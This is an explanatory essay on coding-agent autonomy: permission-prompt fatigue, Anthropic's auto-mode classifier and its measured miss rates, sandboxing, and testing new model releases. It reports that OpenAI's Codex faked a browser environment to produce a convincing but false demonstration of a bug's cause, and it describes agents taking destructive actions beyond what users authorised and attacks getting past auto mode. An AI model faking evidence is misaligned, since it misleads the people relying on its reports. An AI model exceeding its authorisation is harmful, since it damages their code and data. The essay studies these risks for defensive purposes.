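Developers may still treat kinds of task differently, because the 2.1% covers only the differences they share. If one developer trusts the agent with tests but not with design, and another does the opposite, their choices cancel out in the averages and become part of the remaining 70.3%. Even so, 27.6% is a lot. Some developers have better tests or less dangerous work, which would justify giving an agent more freedom. Wu and colleagues also suggest that habit and convenience may matter, and that many tools encourage this by applying one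 permission setting to a whole session or project.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, so the 61% includes developers who were careless about only one, such as web access, where approving a familiar request without reading it can be sensible. The figures for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services.

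The developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't seem to compensate with other safeguards. They tended to approve more actions unread, and Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. But developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, less often approved four types of action unread, including destructive commands.

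Developers who had heard about accidents were not more cautious. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without reading it, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, they did not measure how many prompts each person faced, and heavy users may both hear more stories and see more prompts, which could explain part of the gap. The group that had heard of none had only 46 people. These results give little reason to expect that warnings alone will make developers careful, though they don't show that hearing about accidents makes developers careless.

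The developers also described in their own words what would make them give agents more autonomy. More reliable work was requested in 66% of the 175 answers, but 59% included a request for autonomy to have at least one of three other qualities: observable, so that developers can see what agents do and why (35%), bounded by permissions and other limits (34%), or reversible, so that mistakes do little damage or can be undone (19%). The labels come from one respondent, who wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible".

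The sample does not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and the paid-survey site Prolific, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, too fast or otherwise unreliable. Nearly two-thirds of the people who gave a country lived in the United States, and people who had given up on agents couldn't take part. Respondents reported their own habits, and some may not have wanted to admit approving things without reading them. The main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels, which makes it less likely that one group of careless respondents produced them.

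Another survey suggests why approvals are a poor measure of trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. A tool that learned from such clicks might treat a tired or hurried user as one who trusts it with everything.

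### People against an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic used this kind of fatigue to justify making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex. But if 97% of actions are fine, a careful user would also approve 97%. Users may also reject a plan they consider safe because they prefer another approach.

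To learn what people do when a permission prompt is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what it called a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

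Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116, and testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so a second check by someone like these testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

The payments developer could well do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some testers may have correctly judged that approving the command would do no harm. A developer with access to a live payments system has more reason to read the prompt and can better recognise what looks wrong. But she would also see hundreds of prompts over many days, and the decline within sessions suggests that this would wear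 down her attention.

The 89% also doesn't measure how often the check wrongly blocks ordinary actions, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Staff at an AI company may give clearer instructions than most users, but this does show that the check wasn't blocking everything.

Anthropic benefits commercially when people let agents run for longer, because they use its models more. It also chose the dangerous commands and published the result to support a decision it had already made. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the study to explain, but it does make the choice of comparison important. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in bypass mode, which has almost no protection, and auto mode is clearly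 safer for those users. But Anthropic's engineers conceded at launch that switching could be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flag. For example, if the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, and each mode had six harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%.

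### What auto mode misses

Other tests put the share of dangerous actions that auto mode lets through at between 7% and 81%. At launch, Anthropic reported 17%, based on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. That means about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) doesn't authorise overwriting the repository's history.

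Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the target or the risk vague. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that 37% of the agent's actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

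| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after strengthening | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% |
| Deliberately vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the work was so different. They also tested the April version, which Anthropic has since changed. But vague requests like "move everything to the new library" are common. That request doesn't specify whether the agent may delete the old library, change a shared test database or alter settings that other services use. The developer can make the check more effective by stating which of these actions are allowed.

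Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads, is a separate danger. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

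In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than constant clicking, but notes the 11% it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that got past auto mode most of the time. Willison would rather keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach.

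A better check can also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the testers' catch rate, a dangerous action would get through about every six days, compared with about every 45 days at auto mode's 89%. But if the developer then runs several agents that together take eight times as many actions, one would again get through about every six days.

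Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received prompts, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

### When limits on damage are enough

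Each of the four qualities that Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted changes a different part of the break-even formula. A more reliable agent succeeds more often. The developer catches more failures if the agent is observable and repairs them faster if its work is reversible. The failures she misses do less damage if the agent is bounded. She can't make the model more reliable, but she controls much of the other three qualities.

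She can also limit the damage an agent can do, so that she doesn't have to estimate some risks. Successfully delegating the two-hour task saves her 90 minutes. Suppose there is a small chance that the agent does something destructive that would take sixty working days to repair. If that chance is one in 1,000, the average loss is 29 minutes, and delegating may still be worthwhile. If it is one in 100, the average loss is 288 minutes, far more than she could save. Nobody can measure such rare events well enough to tell her which figure is right, least of all for a model that came out last month. If the agent works on an isolated copy that takes half an hour to replace, the average loss is below 20 seconds in either case, so she doesn't need to know which chance is correct.

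This works only if the harm stays inside the copy and she can undo it. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of those with a known outcome described harm that could not be fully repaired. Sometimes a backup would have made repair possible, but nobody can take back a leaked password or an email to a customer. She should keep such actions out of the agent's reach or approve them herself. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents of all kinds, a model judged 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would need her approval once or twice a day, few enough for her to read each request properly.

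Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command also deleted or overwrote files. Without the system, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With it, the original files survived in all 11, and in eight the agent undid the damage itself after receiving the list of changed files. In the other three, it treated the changes as intended. For example, one script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of deployment. In those three tasks, a user who accepted the changes without looking would have lost the files. The projects were tiny, and the researchers designed both the system and the tasks, but the method doesn't require anyone to predict which commands are dangerous. On 112 ordinary file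 tasks, the system also cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without reducing success.

For the refactoring, the payments developer can give Opus 5.5 a copy of the repository and a test database with invented customers, but no production passwords and no way to push code to the main branch. Inside that copy, auto mode or even bypass mode would be reasonable. If the run goes badly, she loses only the time she spent briefing and checking, so she can start it without knowing whether its chance of success is 40% or 90%.

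The copy protects her only until she merges the result. The converted files then handle real payments, and a mistake in them can do as much damage as if the agent had worked on the live system. She can leave the agent alone all night without a good estimate of its ability, but before she merges she still needs tests and a review that would catch the mistakes it made in April.

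## Testing the limit again when the model changes

The April refactoring is a good probe task because it went wrong in six known files, so the payments developer can give the same job to any newer model and check those files first. Practitioners have several ways of finding and using such tasks, but the evidence for these methods comes mostly from the practitioners' own accounts. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu reports almost never finding good information on whether a recommended way of working is worth adopting.

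### Keeping the tasks that failed

In July 2024 the management professor Ethan Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI can almost do, and to try them again whenever a new model comes out. Willison (2024) quoted this advice and has often repeated it, but hasn't always followed it. In November 2025 Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, described a weekend of early access to that model, which did most of the work on 20 commits to an open-source library. When the access ended on Sunday evening with a few jobs left, Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. The new model may well have been better, but two days of real work had not been hard enough to show it, and Willison had run out of saved tasks that the best models couldn't quite do.

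A saved task needs the state of the code before the attempt, the exact instructions, the reason for the failure and a check that would prove success. For the refactoring, the check is a test that makes a transaction fail halfway.

Ramp, a financial software company, does this with larger problems. In a summer 2026 conversation for Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, told Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, about asking Fable to untangle all the circular imports in Ramp's main Python codebase. Fable made a lot of progress, and Ramp merged much of the code. Sengottuvelu wants to know where the model fails so he can try those problems on the next release. Cherny also gives every new model the same tests, and said Fable was the first to complete them all. But when Fable struggled, he had it coordinate a group of subagents, so the harness may have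 contributed to that result.

A list of tasks that the old model failed makes the next model look like more of an improvement than it is. If tasks behave as they did for METR's GPT-5 agent, one that has failed once has a 17% chance of succeeding on a second attempt with the same model. A developer who retries twelve such tasks should therefore expect two successes even if the model hasn't changed. For tasks that have failed three times in a row, the chance drops to about 6%, so it is worth repeating a failure before adding it to the list. The list also needs some tasks that the old model did reliably, because without them it can't reveal a regression, where a tool gets worse at something it used to do well.

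### Redoing finished work and running code in shadow

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty and has no financial ties to AI companies, was unimpressed by Claude Code at first because touching up its output took longer than writing the code by hand. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes doing every piece of work twice, once by hand and once by getting an agent to match the result without seeing the handwritten version. This was "excruciating", but Hashimoto learned which tasks agents did well and which to keep away from them. Hashimoto also learned that an agent usually fixes its own mistakes if it has a way to check its work. Because models change so quickly, Hashimoto has to keep revising the list of tasks to keep away from agents.

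Few people could do all their work twice every two months, but they can test a new model on work they have already finished. The payments developer can copy the repository as it stood before an old change, remove the later history so that the agent can't find the answer, and give it the original request. She already knows how long the job took her and which faults her reviewers found. She has to be careful with the old tests, though, because a different solution may fail them even if it works equally well.

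Sengottuvelu used another method to find out whether Ramp could rely on code that nobody had read. Fable wrote a large piece of software for Ramp's automated testing system, where a fault would not directly affect the product. Ramp then ran the new code in shadow, alongside the existing system without replacing it. Over a few weeks, the new code was consistently faster. Sengottuvelu gave no figure for how often the two systems disagreed, which would matter more for payments.

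The developer could run the refactored payments code in shadow too, as long as it wrote to a test database and charged nobody. But if one payment in 5,000 fails halfway, a thousand payments have an 82% chance of including no such failure, so she would have to replay old failures or cause new ones on purpose. However many payments she runs, she is testing one piece of code, so a good result counts as one success for the agent.

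### Larger tasks and fewer instructions

Another approach is to give the agent increasingly large tasks until it fails. In February, Willison (2026) recommended an account by Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents. Woolf began with simple programs for collecting YouTube data and worked up to rebuilding much of scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in Rust. For the refactoring, the steps might be 10 files, then 40, then all 200. Each task is only a little bigger than one the agent completed, so when it fails, the developer knows fairly well where the limit is.

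Testing in small steps is slow if capability comes in jumps. Willison (2026) wrote in January that small gains in GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seemed to have tipped them over an "invisible capability line" and suddenly made much harder problems solvable. A developer with a fast, trustworthy automatic check could start with all 200 files and cut the job down only if the agent fails. If she has to read the code herself, starting with ten is better. Failed transactions are the hard part of the job, so ten files that include them are a tougher test than a hundred that don't.

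Old instructions also need testing. Each line in Hashimoto's project file for Ghostty responds to something an agent did wrong, and the file almost completely stopped those mistakes. A newer model might not make them even without the file. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that earlier models sometimes needed instructions repeated, and that Anthropic could later delete the repeats. The newsletter writer Hills quotes Cherny as saying that the Claude Code team had deleted 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) and that users should delete their own project file every six months. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* recommends deleting everything, running the tool, watching where the model fails, adding back only the line that fixes that failure,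 and repeating the process at the next release.

This works for lines that correct a model's bad habits, since a bad habit usually shows up within a few runs. It works poorly for lines that tell the model something it can't otherwise know. If the payments developer deletes a team rule about refunds that is written down nowhere else, weeks may pass before an agent breaks it. She should keep those lines and test only the corrections. If she has recorded which failure led to each correction, she already has a probe task for each one.

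Austin Ray, an engineer at Ramp, applies the same idea to reviews. As models stop making certain kinds of mistakes, Ray sees no point in checking for them. That saves money only if the next model doesn't bring some of those mistakes back.

### What ten tasks can show

Suppose an agent succeeded on 7 of 10 tasks with the old model and 9 of 10 with the new one. This is weak evidence that the new model is better. If the four failures had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the new model would have had at most one of them 29% of the time. By the method used earlier for the jump from 3 in 10 to 8 in 10, this result is about 1.4 times as likely if the success rate has stayed the same as if the new rate is unrelated to the old one. A developer who started out undecided between those two possibilities should now lean slightly towards thinking that the rate has not changed.

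To find out how many tasks she would need, she has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent tasks for each version is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

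For 70% and 90%, the square bracket comes to 1.57. Its square is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² gives 62 tasks per version.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | about 10 |
| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 70% | 90% | 62 |
| 80% | 90% | 199 |
| 80% | 77% | about 2,900 |

A single developer won't notice a three-point decline by testing. Ten tasks are enough to detect only a large change, such as when a kind of work that used to mostly fail now mostly succeeds.

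Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect an improvement. In the best case, the new model succeeds at everything the old one did and at some of the tasks it failed. If the new model succeeds at six tasks the old one failed, and the reverse never happens, that is like six coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens about 3% of the time. If the old model succeeds at 70% of tasks and the new one at 90%, then in the best case 38 tasks give an 80% chance of seeing at least six such improvements. Using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed if the two models' failures are unrelated.

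Often she only needs to know whether the new model beats her break-even rate, which can take much less testing than finding out whether it beats the old model. For the two-hour task with low stakes, the break-even rate was 46%. An agent at that rate would succeed four times in a row less than 5% of the time, so four straight successes are good evidence that a new model's rate is higher. With high stakes and 40 minutes of checking, the break-even rate was 61%, and she would need seven straight successes. With high stakes and the basic 20-minute check, it was 87%, and she would need about 22. Better checks therefore also reduce how much testing a new model needs.

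### Repeated runs, private tasks and predictions

Luu has found that results vary a lot between runs of the same model. If the old and new models each have a 50% chance of passing a task, the old one will fail and the new one will pass a quarter of the time, even though the new one is no better. With three attempts each, the chance that the old one fails all three and the new one passes all three falls to 1 in 64.

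Repeats can't replace different tasks, however. With the pattern METR found for GPT-5, 60 runs spread over 20 tasks, three per task, give about as much information about the average success rate as single runs on 26 tasks. Repeats are best for checking whether the agent does one important job reliably, while new tasks are better for learning how well it does that kind of work in general.

The tasks should also be private, because a model may have trained on public ones. Willison's well-known test asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and readers have long wondered whether AI companies train for it. Dylan Castillo checked by asking seven models to draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, repeating each of the 48 combinations three times. Willison reports that Castillo found no evidence of such training. Coding tasks are at greater risk, because a public repository often contains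 both the task and its solution.

A probe task is a weak test if the only evidence of success comes from the agent, so the developer has to control how the result is checked as well as the task. Luu once asked OpenAI's Codex to prove which change had caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it, but it had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Luu found out only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand.

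Before the runs, she should write down her prediction, what counts as a good result (such as "no failed transaction leaves the database half changed"), and how many runs she will do. If she keeps testing until she gets a good streak, even a model that hasn't improved will eventually produce one.

### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still hurt the people who use it. They begin with an imaginary doctor whose AI predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor no longer looks for them.

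The researchers measured this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, and the developer knows which 20 to do herself. A new agent succeeds on 85, including all 20 that she keeps for herself, but fails 15 of the 80 she delegates. The score is 65/80, or 0.81. Until she discovers what has changed, she gets 15 failures from the better agent where she used to have none, and she doesn't benefit from its new abilities.

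Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people by having online workers decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead choose a perfect calculation, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new kinds of error. If it moved the errors, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

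The effect was easy to see in the game because the errors followed simple, visible rules and workers got immediate feedback. A developer may not discover a fault until two days later, so relearning would take her longer. New errors were also common in real prediction systems. When Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, accuracy improved, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Those figures can't be applied to today's coding models, which are too different.

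A developer can calculate the score for her own test set, but to interpret it she needs to know what an unchanged agent would score. If an agent succeeds on each task 90% of the time, at random, a second run will succeed on only about 90% of the tasks that succeeded in the first. The unchanged agent would therefore score about 0.9, so a score of 0.9 for a new model would not be a reason to worry.

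### Whether people notice

People are not very good at spotting harmful updates. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (October 2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat had 280 people correct an agent in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, the program offered an updated agent based on their corrections. Most participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them, knowing that an update could make the agent worse.

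Some participants saw the two agents on the board where they had just given their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse overall, only 42.0% of them chose correctly, which is worse than chance. Others saw a board on which the two agents' scores differed most, and 72.7% of them chose correctly. The game is far removed from software and the participants weren't experts, but developers often test updates in a similar way. A developer who complains about one fault and then reruns only that task after an update will learn whether the fault is gone, but little else. To find the tasks on which two versions differ, she has to run both on a varied set.

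Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research as evidence that users often keep their trust in a system after an update lowers its performance. Trust can also be slow to recover. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident mistakes reduced people's trust over many later interactions. The two findings are compatible if people miss a subtle decline but remember errors they saw. A developer could then rely on a faulty version for weeks and, after seeing its errors, keep avoiding the tool even when the vendor has fixed it.

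Developers may miss a model change even when they are looking for one. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) found in *What Lies Beneath?* that people who used face recognition to identify historical photographs had difficulty noticing when the tool's model changed. Wang and Yin's (2023) experiment in *Watch Out for Updates* found that changing an AI's explanations in an update could affect how much people said they trusted it, but not how often they followed its advice.

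### Two declines in Claude's quality

Anthropic has twice published an account of a decline in quality that users noticed before the company understood it. The first decline came in August and early September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models overlapped. One fault affected a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and got worse from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September, according to the company's *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Users complained of inconsistent answers, and some output contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

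At first the complaints looked like ordinary variation. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Detailed reports from users helped identify the faults.

In spring 2026 the models were fine but Claude Code was not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes:

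| What Anthropic changed | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug kept clearing it on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, made odd tool choices, and probably used up limits faster |
| Told the model to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

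Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. The bug that wrongly cleared the model's reasoning had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. After its release, the engineers took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the problem. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem it caused only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

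InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that users had very different experiences depending on when they worked and which features they used. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would not have experienced the forgetfulness. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". It also reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt the company had dismissed real complaints. Even after the explanation, one user doubted that Anthropic had found everything.

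The payments developer made her attempt in late April, after the last fix, so none of these changes explains her six broken files. But Anthropic had shipped Opus 4.7 with an instruction that made it worse, so anyone who tried it in its first four days could easily have blamed the model for problems the instruction caused.

### Finding the cause of a change

If an agent seems worse this month, the developer can rule out explanations by changing one thing at a time and starting each test from the same saved copy of the code.

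| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Settings | Compare the model name and reasoning effort with her notes, set both explicitly and rerun |
| Harness | Run the same model in an older version of the harness |
| Model | Run the older model in the current harness |
| A fault in the vendor's servers | Repeat the run on another day |
| Chance | Repeat each run several times |
| Rising expectations | Mix old saved results with new ones and grade them without knowing which is which |

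Developers can check their settings first because it takes only a minute. In March 2026 Anthropic announced the lower default inside Claude Code and added reminders, but most users kept it. Server faults are hard to identify because they come and go.

After two months with a good model, a developer gives it harder work and sees more failures, and can easily overlook that their expectations have risen while the tool is as good as ever. Old results are the best protection against this mistake. Willison's small testing tool smevals, released in July 2026, records each run with its model, prompts and harness, and grades the results as a separate step, so a developer can regrade output from months ago by current standards. Setting up such tests for agents is still laborious. Armin Ronacher, another developer whom Willison quotes, calls testing the hardest problem in building agents, because they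 depend on so much of the system around them.

### A schedule for one release

The payments developer could test a new model in about two and a half hours of her own time, spread over several days. She first needs ten saved tasks, which might take half a day to prepare but can be reused for later releases. Six are ordinary jobs that her current model does reliably, and four are jobs it has failed repeatedly. She keeps a test for each task outside the agent's copy of the code.

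| When | What she does | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| A week after release | Reads other users' reports, sets the model and effort explicitly, and writes down a prediction for each task | 20 min |
| That night | Runs all ten tasks three times each in isolated copies, then reads the results in the morning | 40 min |
| Next day | Has the agent convert ten files of the refactoring, including the six that broke in April | 30 min |
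| The day after | Has it convert 40 more files, if the first ten were correct | 30 min |
| That night | Repeats the ten saved tasks without the old corrections in the project file | 30 min |

If one of the six reliable tasks fails at least twice in three runs, she keeps the old model for that kind of work and looks for the cause. If an unchanged agent has a 95% chance of succeeding on each run, this rule would give a false alarm at about 4% of releases. It would detect a collapse to 20% on one task 90% of the time, but a milder decline to 80% on all six only about half the time.

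For the refactoring, the best check is to run the old and new code on the same randomly generated payments and compare what each leaves in the database. Luu recommends this kind of random testing over asking a model to look for bugs because, in Luu's experience, it usually finds more bugs with fewer false alarms. But models tend to write random tests that miss basic cases unless someone tells them what to vary. She should therefore tell the agent to interrupt transactions at every step, and confirm that the comparison flags the faulty code from April before relying on the comparison.

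She stops testing when no further result could change what she does next. If the agent gets failed transactions wrong in the first ten files, she records the result and the reason, does the urgent files by hand and tries again with the next model. If 50 files pass, more testing is pointless because the remaining 150 are the actual work. She also stops when her time runs out, even if the last failure was interesting.

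Doing the refactoring by hand would take her fifteen working days, and handing it over successfully would save about thirteen. At eight hours a day, she recovers the two and a half hours spent testing if it raises the chance of a successful handover by about 2.4 percentage points. Testing is less worthwhile for someone whose work consists of small jobs that the current model already does well. Testing every new Opus model would take 12 to 22 hours a year at the recent pace, and testing every rival could take far longer. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) informally counted five changes of best model in November 2025. Testing after each change would have taken her more than twelve hours that month.

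Waiting for other people's reports takes almost no effort, and thousands of users will find faults that she would miss with ten tasks. If she had waited a week, she would have avoided the brief-answers instruction in Opus 4.7 and the image bug in GPT-6 Sol. Waiting longer is less useful. Opus 4.7 had already been out for a week when Anthropic explained what had happened to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Other users also can't tell her whether Opus 5.5 handles failed transactions in her payments service. She can find that out herself with ten files and half an hour.
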